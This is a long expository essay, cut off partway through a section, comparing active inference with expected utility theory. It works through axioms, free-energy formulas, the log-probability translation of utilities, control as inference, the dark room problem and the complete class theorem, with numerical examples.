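# Active Inference and Expected Utility Maximization: One Theory or Two?

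## The two theories and what would make them one

Expected utility theory and active inference are mathematical theories of how an agent, which may be a person, animal, robot or program, chooses what to do when it is unsure what will happen. Expected utility theory developed in economics, statistics and philosophy. It is the orthodox account of rational choice, in which an agent ranks its actions by the average utility of their outcomes, weighting each outcome by its probability. Active inference came from theoretical neuroscience. An active inference agent has a probability distribution over outcomes instead of a utility function. It acts to make outcomes match this distribution and to reduce its uncertainty about the world.

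Defenders of each theory have argued that theirs contains the other. Whether they are right depends on both the mathematics and what they mean by "contains".

### Expected utility

A walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. In the version of the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has a utility of 0, and walking dry with free hands has a utility of 10. The expected utility of an action a is

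EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here o stands for an outcome, P(o | a) for the probability of that outcome if the agent does a, and U(o) for its utility. Σ means adding up the products for all possible outcomes. Carrying the umbrella scores 5. Leaving it at home scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should carry it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern explained in 1944 where such numbers could come from. They began with an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield prizes with known probabilities, and laid down four axioms for those preferences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C,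 some gamble between A and C is as good to the agent as B. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, as long as it chooses as if it did.

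Choices between gambles also measure utility. Suppose someone ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as a holiday, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok has 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, because the axioms determine utility only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant, neither of which changes any choice. Other changes can alter a choice even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. If the walker's utilities are 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the order stays the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

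The economist Maurice Allais published a famous counterexample to independence in the early 1950s. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the same as the first, except that a 66% chance of $2,400 in each option is replaced by a 66% chance of nothing. Under independence, this change can't affect the ranking, so no utility function over the prizes fits both choices.

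Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities in each lottery as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage instead derived both a utility function and a unique probability function from axioms about preferences between acts whose results depend on how the world turns out. Philosophers usually interpret these functions as the agent's desires and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, in its section on the theory's rivals, that expected utility theory can therefore be understood in two ways. Either utilities and probabilities are basic and the theory specifies what the agent should prefer, or preferences are basic and the numbers merely summarize them.

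### Choosing in sequence, with hidden states

Most agents make a series of choices, which researchers in artificial intelligence and operations research model as a Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines this process by four parts: the possible states of the world, the agent's possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each action in each state. The agent maximizes the expected sum of its rewards. It can find the best plan by backward induction, starting with the last step, where the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. That reward is the state's value with one step left. The agent uses these values to find the best action in each state with two steps left, and so on back to the present.

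An agent that plans backwards has to predict what its later self will choose. Ulysses would most like to sail past the sirens unbound and continue home. He foresees that once he hears them he will stay, so he has the crew tie him to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this sophisticated approach with a naive one, in which Ulysses sets off unbound because the path he likes best starts that way.

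The agent often cannot see which state the world is in, so it plans from a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent in a row of four squares, where the third square is the goal and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent west, but the agent stays put if a wall is in the way. At first it gives each of the three non-goal squares a probability of one third. It moves east and does not see the goal, so by Bayes' rule the probabilities of the first, second and fourth squares become 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736.

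These few numbers contain all the information in the agent's history about where it is. The belief state can therefore serve as the state of an ordinary Markov decision process, and backward induction works as before. The result is a tree of instructions that gives a first action and then a next action for each possible observation. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since in general every action does both. Stopping to read a sign is worthwhile if the better choices it makes possible outweigh the delay.

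### Active inference

An active inference agent works from a generative model, a joint probability distribution over hidden states and the observations they cause. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) write this model as a variant of the same partially observable decision process, with a distribution of preferences in place of Kaelbling and colleagues' reward function.

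Perception, in this theory, means inferring the hidden state s from an observation o. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, but for a rich model the sum over all possible states is too large to compute. The agent instead holds an approximate belief, Q(s), and adjusts it to lower a quantity called variational free energy:

F = E[ ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s) ] = −ln P(o) + KL[ Q(s) ‖ P(s | o) ]

E is the average over Q(s), and ln is the natural logarithm. P(o, s) is the joint probability of the observation and the state under the generative model. The term −ln P(o) is the surprise, which is large when the observation is improbable under the model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are equal. P(s | o) is the exact belief about the state that Bayes' rule gives after the observation. Since the divergence is never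 negative, free energy is an upper bound on surprise, and it equals surprise when the agent's belief Q(s) matches P(s | o).

An animal enters a burrow that is equally likely to be warm or cold. Its skin reports the temperature correctly nine times in ten, and the animal feels warmth. If its belief stays at fifty-fifty, its free energy is 1.204 nats. (A nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural; the result of a fair coin toss has 0.693 nats of information.) If its belief moves to 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold, its free energy falls to 0.693 nats, which equals the surprise of feeling warmth.

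Action needs another quantity, because the observations in question have not happened yet. The agent scores each action by its expected free energy, G, and a lower score is better. Its goals enter through the preference distribution, written C(o) here, which gives high probability to the outcomes the agent wants. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, set out the one-step case in its two usual forms. One is risk plus ambiguity:

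G(a) = KL[ Q(o | a) ‖ C(o) ] + E[ H[ P(o | s) ] ]

Q(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to observing o after action a. The first term, the risk, is the divergence of these predictions from the preferences. In the second term, P(o | s) is the probability that state s produces observation o, and H is entropy, the uncertainty in a distribution. This term, the ambiguity, is the entropy of P(o | s) averaged over the states the agent expects after a. It is high when observations reveal little about the states that produced them.

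The other form is minus pragmatic value, minus epistemic value:

G(a) = − E[ ln C(o) ] − E[ KL[ Q(s | o, a) ‖ Q(s | a) ] ]

Both averages are taken over the observations the agent expects. Pragmatic value, E[ ln C(o) ], is the expected log of the preference distribution. In the epistemic value, Q(s | a) is the agent's belief, before observing anything, about the state it will be in after a, and Q(s | o, a) is its belief after observing o. The divergence between them is the information the agent would gain from the observation.

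The risk-and-ambiguity form and the pragmatic-and-epistemic form are the same quantity. The risk equals minus the pragmatic value, minus the entropy of the predicted observations. The epistemic value is that entropy minus the ambiguity. As *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains, the risk-and-ambiguity form still contains the epistemic value, with the entropy in the risk term and the ambiguity as the other term.

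Now let the animal choose between two burrows, each as likely to be warm as cold. In the first, its skin is right nine times in ten. In the second, a draught makes its skin no better than a coin toss. Its preference distribution gives 0.8 to feeling warm and 0.2 to feeling cold, and it expects to feel warm half the time in either place. In nats, the scores are:

| | First burrow | Second burrow |
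|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Pragmatic value | −0.916 | −0.916 |
| Epistemic value | 0.368 | 0 |
| G | 0.548 | 0.916 |

The first burrow scores better only because the animal would learn more there. The animal does not always choose it, though. Sweeney and colleagues make the probability of an action proportional to exp(−γG) multiplied by a prior that represents habit. The precision, γ, determines how strictly the agent follows its scores. With no habits, the animal picks the first burrow 59% of the time when γ = 1 and 98% of the time when γ = 10.

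Published definitions of G differ. Some researchers define preferences over hidden states instead of outcomes. Da Costa and colleagues show that this adds a further divergence to the risk, between the beliefs the agent would hold after an observation and those its preferences imply. They assume this term is small and drop it. Some versions of G also include a reward, called novelty, for information about the model's own parameters. The version with preferences over outcomes is the easiest to compare with expected utility, which also assigns value to outcomes.

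A more serious difference appears when the agent plans several steps ahead. The standard method scores a fixed sequence of actions. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out that such a score does not represent later choices that depend on what the agent has seen by then. The instruction trees of Kaelbling and colleagues contain these choices. Sophisticated inference, a form of active inference, is meant to include them by planning recursively and accounting for what the agent will later believe and do. The result of comparing the two theories over several steps can therefore depend on which form of active inference one uses.

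### The free energy principle is a separate claim

Many accounts derive active inference from the free energy principle, which Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, present as a much broader claim about self-organizing systems in general. The principle concerns any system that keeps itself in a steady state away from equilibrium and has a boundary through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. According to the principle, one can construe such a system as minimizing variational free energy, and therefore as inferring the state of its surroundings. Millidge and colleagues class active inference as a process theory, a concrete proposal about algorithms, and discuss disputes over the principle's assumptions in a long appendix.

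Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who originated the free energy principle, compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which is not enough on its own to work out how to throw a ball (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022, *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*). He does not offer it as an ordinary empirical hypothesis. In the paper's account, a researcher makes a falsifiable claim by committing to a specific generative model.

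Active inference can be formulated without the free energy principle. In *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, Patrick Kenny (2025) objects that the two are usually conflated, and builds a version of active inference that minimizes a single KL divergence for both perception and action, without using expected free energy. For action, that divergence differs from one form of expected free energy only by an entropy term. Sweeney and colleagues keep expected free energy (G) but treat its minimization as a postulate about how the agent decides, like the postulate that agents maximize expected utility.

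That seems the right level for a comparison. An agent could minimize G even if the free energy principle were false. And if the principle is true of everything that persists behind a boundary, it is also true of a persisting expected utility maximizer, so we cannot use it to determine which of the two rules a given agent follows.

### How the comparison became a dispute

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, opened the argument by questioning whether reward is needed to explain adaptive behaviour. They tested this on the mountain-car problem, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car has to roll back up one slope before it can climb the other. They specified a distribution of desired states and let the agent minimize free energy in both perception and action; expected free energy was not yet part of the theory. The agent reproduced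 the behaviour that reward-based methods find, and they concluded that "we do not need to invoke the notion of reward, value or utility". The simulation shows that an agent can solve the problem without anyone writing down a reward, but it is weaker evidence that the agent has nothing like one, since they still had to specify which states it should desire.

Later the claim became that active inference contains expected utility theory. Da Costa and colleagues present expected utility as what remains of G after removing ambiguity and the value of information. Sweeney and colleagues report that active inference has been "widely promoted" as subsuming expected utility theory, but they also write that it "can be understood as Bayesian decision theory implemented via variational inference", which comes close to making active inference a case of expected utility theory. In 2025, Richard Ngo, writing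 in the field of AI safety, proposed a way to bring the two theories together.

### Four senses of "one theory"

Some of this disagreement is about mathematics. A good deal of it comes from people meaning different things when they call two theories the same. There are at least four things they could mean:

1. Each theory can represent any behaviour that the other can.
2. Under one fixed translation between them, the theories rank actions alike.
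3. They take the same things as given: beliefs, goals and a scale of preference.
4. They predict the same behaviour in new situations.

Representing behaviour is the easiest to achieve. Suppose an observer sees the animal choose the first burrow repeatedly. An active inference theorist attributes this to epistemic value. An expected utility theorist can say that the animal likes the first burrow and assign it a higher utility. Both accounts fit, but the expected utility theorist chose the utility function after seeing the choices, and that much freedom makes a fit easy to get.

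A fixed translation removes this freedom. The usual one sets the utility of an outcome equal to the log of its probability under the preference distribution. Both burrows then have an expected utility of −0.916, as long as the animal has no later decision in which to use what it learns. An expected utility maximizer is therefore indifferent between them, while an agent that chooses by G prefers the first. So the two theories do not rank actions alike in every problem under this translation, and the remaining task is to find the class of problems in which they do. A different translation, such as one that attaches utility to the agent's beliefs as well as to outcomes, is allowed if it is used for every problem.

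Expected utility theory and active inference can agree about many rankings, but they start from different inputs. Expected utility theory starts from probabilities and utilities, or from preferences alone, and the scale of the utilities is arbitrary. Active inference needs a generative model, a preference distribution, a precision and a prior over habits, and the scale of the preference distribution matters. For example, suppose the animal is offered a third burrow, where it will feel warm six times in ten but learn nothing about the true temperature. With preferences of 0.8 for warm and 0.2 for cold, choosing the first burrow over the third loses 0.139 nats of pragmatic value and gains 0.368 nats of epistemic value, so the first burrow has the lower G. With preferences of 0.99 and 0.01, the animal still prefers feeling warm to feeling cold, but the loss rises to 0.460 nats and the third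 burrow has the lower G. If felt warmth and cold are the only outcomes that carry utility, an expected utility maximizer picks the third burrow in both cases, because all utility functions that rank one of two outcomes above the other are rescalings of each other.

The hardest test is to fit each theory to the same record of choices, hold the fitted quantities fixed, and compare their predictions when the situation changes. Suppose the draught moves from the second burrow to the first. The theorist who said the animal likes the first burrow expects it to stay there. The active inference theorist expects it to switch, and so does an expected utility theorist who gave the animal a utility for accurate beliefs. All three accounts fit the old choices equally well, so only the animal's next choices can show that one of them is wrong.

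## Writing preferences as probabilities

The usual translation between the two theories turns preference probabilities into utilities by taking logs. A theorist who starts from utilities has to do the reverse and turn numbers on an arbitrary scale into probabilities that add up to one.

### From utility to probability and back

The probabilities should rank gambles exactly as the utilities do. Rescaling utilities changes no choice, so it is enough if the log of the preference distribution is a rescaled version of the utility:

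ln C(o) = β × U(o) + k

Here β is the inverse temperature, which can be any positive number, and k is a constant. Taking exponentials gives C(o) = exp(k) × exp(β × U(o)). Exponentials are always positive, so no outcome gets a negative probability. The probabilities must also add up to one, and this determines k. If Z is the sum of exp(β × U(o)) over all outcomes, then

C(o) = exp(β × U(o)) / Z

Going back is a matter of taking logs: U(o) = (ln C(o) + ln Z) / β. The Z term is the same for every outcome and makes no difference to any choice. Averaging over the outcomes of an action a gives

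E[ ln C(o) ] = β × EU(a) − ln Z

The left side is pragmatic value. It rises whenever expected utility rises, so the two always put actions in the same order.

For the walker with the umbrella, an inverse temperature of 0.2 gives these numbers:

| Outcome | Utility | exp(0.2 × U) | Preference probability | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, hands free | 10 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.408 |
| Carrying the umbrella | 5 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.408 |
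| Wet | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.408 |

Carrying the umbrella has a pragmatic value of −1.408. Leaving it at home has a value of 0.6 × (−2.408) + 0.4 × (−0.408) = −1.608. Carrying it is therefore better by 0.2 nats, which is the original difference of one unit of utility multiplied by 0.2.

These probabilities represent how strongly the walker prefers each outcome, not how likely it is. A walker who leaves the umbrella at home gets wet with probability 0.6, but the preference distribution assigns that outcome a probability of 0.090.

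### Utility as description length

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) also interprets the translation in terms of data compression, in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes, using −log₂ p bits for an outcome with probability p. A code designed for the walker's preference distribution needs 0.59 bits to describe being dry with free hands, 2.03 bits for carrying the umbrella and 3.47 bits for getting wet. The average description length is 2.03 bits if the walker takes the umbrella and 2.32 if not. Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing the outcome's average description length in a code designed for the agent's preference distribution.

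The average length has two parts, written here in nats:

−E[ ln C(o) ] = H[ Q(o | a) ] + KL[ Q(o | a) ‖ C(o) ]

The first part is the entropy of the predicted outcomes, and the second is the risk term of expected free energy. An expected utility maximizer minimizes the sum of the two, so an agent that minimizes risk alone can choose differently. If the walker observes only which of the three outcomes occurs, carrying the umbrella has no entropy and a risk of 1.408. Leaving it at home has an entropy of 0.673 and a risk of 0.935, so a walker who minimizes risk alone should leave it.

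This disagreement depends on how the modeller describes the outcomes. johnswentworth shows that adding variables to the description can always give every action the same entropy. For the walker, it is enough to record the weather even when the umbrella is up. Both actions then have an entropy of 0.673, and the umbrella again has the lower risk, 0.954 against 1.154. The utilities are unchanged, but the preference probability of carrying an umbrella has risen from 0.245 to 0.393 because it now covers two outcomes instead of one.

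A commenter on the post, localdeity, objected to equating optimization with compression. Suppose an agent likes a random three quarters of a world's 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. Reaching a liked state may matter enormously to the agent, yet specifying one still takes 99.58 bits instead of 100. This doesn't refute the equation, because the modeller's choice of β sets how much the code lengths of liked and disliked states differ. But the example does count against picturing every utility maximizer as forcing the world into a small set of states.

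### Scale and infinite sums

If β is 1 instead of 0.2, the walker's preference probabilities become 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. Expected utility theory treats the two scales as equivalent, but in active inference the umbrella's lead in pragmatic value grows from 0.2 nats to 1 nat. This outweighs the 0.673 nats of entropy, so even a walker who observes only the three original outcomes and chooses by risk now takes the umbrella. As in the animal's choice between burrows, the scale determines how much weight getting what one wants has relative to gaining information.

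Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013) point out in *The anatomy of choice* that utility can never exceed zero when it is defined as the log of a probability. This limit doesn't affect choice, which depends only on differences in utility. But an outcome with a preference probability of exactly zero has a utility of minus infinity. The agent would refuse any gamble with the slightest chance of that outcome, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.

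The translation fails when Z is infinite. If an agent values every additional paperclip equally, without limit, the exponentials grow with the number of paperclips, and no constant can make them sum to one. Daniel Kokotajlo raised this case in the comments on the description-length post. Z can also be infinite when utilities are bounded, for example when infinitely many outcomes all have a utility of 1. Expected utility theory still applies in that case, because every gamble has an expected utility of 1.

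The scale β can determine whether a preference distribution exists. Let the possible outcomes be the whole numbers n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with utility −ln n. With β = 1, the normalizing sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so there is no preference distribution. With β = 2, the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which comes to about 1.645, so the distribution exists. Expected utility theory treats the two scaled utility functions, −ln n and −2 ln n, as identical.

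johnswentworth replies that the problem disappears for finite sets of outcomes, and that in other cases one can leave the distribution without a normalizing constant and compare only differences in description length. That saves the ranking of outcomes. It gives up the probability distribution, though, and with it any hope of treating the preferences as beliefs. Expected utility theory has its own trouble with unbounded utilities: de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proved that for an agent that considers all computable environments, and under a few further assumptions, they leave the expected utility of every policy undefined.

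### Prior beliefs in place of rewards

In the early 2010s, Friston and his colleagues wanted to replace reward and cost functions in the theory of control with prior beliefs, not just translate one into the other. *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) sets out two ways of doing this.

One way to write preferences as probabilities starts with a solved Markov decision process. The modeller takes the transition probabilities between states under the best policy and gives them to the agent as its prior belief about how the world changes. The agent infers its current state, predicts the next one from this belief, and acts to bring about the observation it considers most likely. Low-reward states are now surprising, so the agent avoids them. Its behaviour matches the best policy exactly, but finding that policy required a reward function. The construction therefore shows that beliefs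 can store the solution to a decision problem, but not that an agent can do without goals.

In the other approach, the modeller specifies only a prior belief about the final state, along with any costs of control. The agent's model includes its own future actions as hidden variables and runs backwards in time from the goal. The agent infers the sequence of actions connecting its present state to the goal. Friston and his co-authors apply this to the mountain-car problem, with 1,024 combinations of position and velocity, and five levels of force. The goal is a belief that the car will end up at the parking place with zero velocity, and the agent has to infer the detour up the opposite slope within a single trial.

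They also argue that prior beliefs can specify behaviour that no value function can. Someone who is walking repeatedly returns to the same leg positions. No function of the state can keep rising all the way round this loop and end at the value where it began, but a prior belief can specify the order of the positions. The argument is right about functions that assign value to single states. It doesn't limit expected utility theory, in which a whole sequence of states can be an outcome and have a utility.

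Friston and colleagues motivate the programme with a charge of circularity. They object that optimal behaviour is defined as behaviour that maximizes value, and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximizes. The charge is fair against a theorist who infers utilities from an agent's choices and then presents them as the cause of those same choices. It doesn't apply to a theorist who uses utilities only to summarize preferences, or to one who measures them in one set of choices and uses them to predict another. Explaining behaviour by a prior belief inferred from that same behaviour would be just as circular.

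They answer that prior beliefs have a separate origin, because learning and natural selection shape them more slowly than perception does. That would remove the circularity, but rewards can have the same origin. An animal could inherit a liking for sugar as easily as an expectation of it. They acknowledge that beliefs and costs are to some extent interchangeable, and connect this with the complete class theorem, a result in statistics about which decision rules are optimal for some pair of beliefs and costs. The 2013 paper by Friston and colleagues treats value as a consequence of behaviour. An agent visits some states more than others, and we may label those states valuable, so their value can't explain the visits.

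### Success as evidence

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn to maximize reward, turned goals into probabilities in a different way. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes their approach, called control as inference. The agent's model has an extra variable for each time step, which equals 1 if the step was "optimal". The probability that it equals 1 is the exponential of the reward. Rewards must not exceed zero, or this probability would be greater than one. Subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them ensures this. The agent then assumes that every step was optimal and infers what it must have done.

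By Bayes' rule, the probability of a course of events, given success, is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the exponential of its total reward. If each action has only one possible result, the most probable course is the one with the highest total reward, as it should be.

This no longer holds when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action has a certain reward of −2.5, and a risky one has a reward of 0 with probability 0.1 and −10 with probability 0.9. The risky action is much worse on average, at −9. But the probability of "success" after it is 0.1 × exp(0) + 0.9 × exp(−10) = 0.10004, compared with exp(−2.5) = 0.082 after the safe action, so inference favours the risky action. An agent that takes the risky action and assumes success becomes 99.96% sure that it got the reward of 0.

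According to Levine, the agent goes wrong because it reasons as if it could influence its luck. The remedy is to hold the probabilities of events at their true values and let the agent infer only its own actions. The agent then maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of its choices, and in the example it picks the safe action about 665 times as often as the risky one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) divides the rewards by a temperature. As that temperature approaches zero, the agent maximizes expected reward alone.

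Goals can thus be treated as evidence in an inference, as long as something keeps them from changing the agent's view of the world. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) also objects that the exponential of the reward is not the real probability that an action is optimal. An agent that treats it as that probability can end up with "arbitrarily poor posteriors" and explore badly even in simple problems. The optimality variable is a way to include utilities in a probability calculation, and the agent has no evidence about it in the ordinary sense.

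### Wishful perception

Control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and adds the agent's goals from outside, through an optimality variable. Active inference has no such variable and instead biases the model itself towards what the agent prefers. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, see this as the main difference between the two approaches.

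Taken literally, this would be bad for perception. Suppose the animal in the burrow uses its preference for warmth as its prior belief about the temperature. Its skin, which is right nine times in ten, senses cold. With an even prior, the animal would give warmth a probability of 0.1. With a prior of 0.8 for warmth, that probability rises to 0.31, and with a prior of 0.99 it rises to 0.92. A strong enough preference for warmth would therefore lead the animal to conclude that it was warm even when its skin sensed cold.

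Something like this happens in the 2013 model of Friston and colleagues. The agent estimates its current state from its latest observation, from what it believed a moment before, and from how valuable each state would be for its plans. The precision of its beliefs about action multiplies the influence of value. At zero precision, the agent sees accurately but has no basis for choosing, while at very high precision it chooses decisively and is prone to false perceptions. The paper treats this as a model of human optimism and suggests a metaphorical parallel with the hallucinations and delusions of schizophrenia.

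Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, accept that thinking is "wishful" in active inference but argue that this does not threaten knowledge. Someone who predicts a cup of coffee in their hand will keep having a prediction error if there is no coffee in the house. And an agent that keeps getting what it predicts must have a model that at least roughly resembles the world, since its success would otherwise be a miracle.

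This reply addresses errors that lead to failure but not errors that do the agent little harm, and Fisher and Hohwy expect many of those. They cite the optimism bias, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes, which researchers have observed in people, rats, pigs, bees and many other animals. Preferences that influenced beliefs would produce this bias, but it is weak evidence for active inference because an expected utility maximizer with optimistic beliefs would behave the same way.

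### The dark room

In their 2009 paper, Friston and colleagues wrote that "if you search out things you expect, you will avoid surprises". Critics replied that the surest way to avoid surprises is to find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem* describes this as a way to "hack" any mind whose core aim is to minimize prediction error.

Defenders answer that surprise is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable an agent's surroundings are from how improbable they are for that kind of agent. If a creature's model gives a long stay in darkness a probability of 0.01, each one carries 4.6 nats of surprise, however certain the creature is that the light will stay off. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might feel at home in the dark.

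Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue in *Controlled Optimism* that a hungry creature looks for food, instead of learning to expect hunger, because some predictions have such high precision that the creature changes the world to fit them. Predictions about the state of the body have this high precision from birth, and others acquire it through habit or from parents and peers.

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues rely on epistemic value instead. An agent that minimizes expected free energy over a period of time seeks information, and there is soon nothing left to learn in a dark room. The agent therefore leaves, but it won't head for the kitchen unless it also prefers being fed.

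So the solution depends on predictions of full stomachs and adequate water, which Sun and Firestone's *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* describes as a bias towards optimism. The agent must keep these predictions even when the evidence is against them, and act to make them true. Most people would call such predictions desires. Confidence alone doesn't turn a forecast into a goal. A person with an empty cupboard and no money may be quite sure of going hungry tonight, but would still accept an offer of dinner.

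### Are the preferences beliefs?

The standard discrete models keep the probabilities that express preferences separate from those that express beliefs. In the formulation of Da Costa and colleagues, the variational free energy that governs perception contains only the generative model of how states cause observations. The preference distribution enters only when the agent scores its actions. An animal built this way that feels cold assigns a probability of 0.1 to being warm, whether it wants warmth mildly or desperately. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) also writes preferences as a separate factor in the model and attaches them only to future observations.

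Planning requires this separation because an agent has to predict what each action would really lead to before it can tell which one serves its goal. If the walker believed that the chance of staying dry with free hands was 0.665 whatever they did, that belief would give them no reason to take an umbrella. Even the formula that Millidge and colleagues give for expected free energy averages over unbiased predictions, and the bias appears only inside the logarithm.

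In a simulation from Friston's 2013 paper, an agent has 16 rounds in which to accept a low offer or hold out for a high one, and the low offer may disappear while it waits. Friston and colleagues assign a utility of 4 to having accepted the high offer, 2 to having accepted the low one, and 1 to each of the three states in which the agent has accepted neither. They say that the agent "believes" it is 7.39 times as likely to accept the high offer as the low one. Their formula for converting utilities to probabilities gives accepting the high offer a probability of 0.78. But the chance that a high offer ever arrives is at most a half, and the agent's model of how offers change reflects this. The agent therefore has two distributions over the same final states, one predicted by its model and one derived from the utilities, and it picks the plan that brings them closest together.

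Philosophers often distinguish beliefs, which should change to fit the world, from desires, which move the agent to change the world. By that distinction, the generative model contains beliefs and the preference distribution contains desires. Active inference has added a common format by writing both as probability distributions, so an agent can measure the distance between them in nats.

The boundary is less clear if preferences can be learned from evidence, as Fisher and Hohwy allow. A learned preference looks rather like a belief about what is good. The philosopher David Lewis argued in "Desire as Belief" (1988) that decision theory doesn't allow desires in general to be equated with such beliefs. Suppose that how much someone desires A always equals the probability they give to A being good. In the version of decision theory that Lewis used, learning that A is true doesn't change how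 desirable A is, because its desirability was already calculated on the supposition that A is true. So learning A could never change the probability that A is good either, and A would always have to be independent of the proposition that A is good.

Ordinary learning can make two independent propositions dependent. Suppose a person treats A and "A is good" as independent, gives each a probability of 1/2, and then learns that at least one of them is true. The probability that A is good rises to 2/3, but its probability given A is still 1/2, so the two propositions are no longer independent and the equation fails.

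Lewis's proof does not apply directly to active inference, where the preference probability of an outcome is not the probability that the outcome is good. But his method still applies, which is to test whether a supposed belief changes with the evidence as a belief must. After a month of cold burrows, the animal should think the next one more likely to be cold. Its preference for warmth need not change, and in the standard models it stays as the modeller set it.

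In *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, Gershman (2019) asks why utility should follow probability. Someone born into poverty may be very likely to go without basic goods, but going without them is still bad. Defenders can reply that evolution gave us the belief that harmful states are improbable, because ancestors who spent much of their time in such states left fewer descendants. Gershman argues that, whether or not this is plausible, a theorist who may choose the probabilities to match the utilities has produced a "notational variant" of Bayesian decision theory, which is expected utility maximization with beliefs that follow Bayes' rule. For pragmatic value, this equivalence follows directly from the algebra of the translation, but epistemic value needs a separate argument.

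Gershman sees two ways the theories could still make different predictions. If the brain works with probabilities, it might carry out the calculation differently and so make different errors. Or the utility of an outcome might not match the log of its probability. Gershman grants that a theorist can always write utilities as log probabilities, but whether those probabilities match the agent's actual beliefs is an empirical question. To test this, an experimenter could make an outcome more frequent without making it better or worse. If the subject's forecasts changed but its preferences didn't, a theory that equated preferences with forecasts would be wrong, and the preference distribution would be a utility function in another notation.

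## What the complete class theorem proves

The log translation turns a given set of utilities into probabilities. To argue that beliefs can replace loss functions altogether, active inference researchers often cite a more general result, the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947). Some of these researchers overstate the theorem by summarizing it as proof that any behaviour is optimal under some prior beliefs. The agents it describes still minimize an expected loss.

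### Rules, risks and priors

Wald considered someone who has to act without knowing the state of the world, but who may first observe something that depends on it. A loss function L(a, θ) gives the cost of action a in state θ, so it is a utility function with the sign reversed. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, defines a decision rule, δ, as a function that assigns an action to every possible observation y. The rule's risk in a state is its average loss there:

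R(δ, θ) = Σᵧ P(y | θ) × L(δ(y), θ)

This risk is a different quantity from the risk term in expected free energy. Suppose a walker wears heavy waterproofs only when the forecast predicts rain, and the forecast is right eight times in ten. The loss is 4 for wearing waterproofs on a dry day or getting soaked, and 0 for the right choice. The rule's risk is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 in either weather.

One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. To compare admissible rules, the walker can give each state a prior probability π(θ) and average each rule's risks, using these probabilities as weights, to get its expected loss. A rule with the lowest expected loss for some prior is called a Bayes rule, which is different from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs. Rougier shows that the walker can find a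 Bayes rule by updating the prior after each observation and taking the action with the lowest expected loss.

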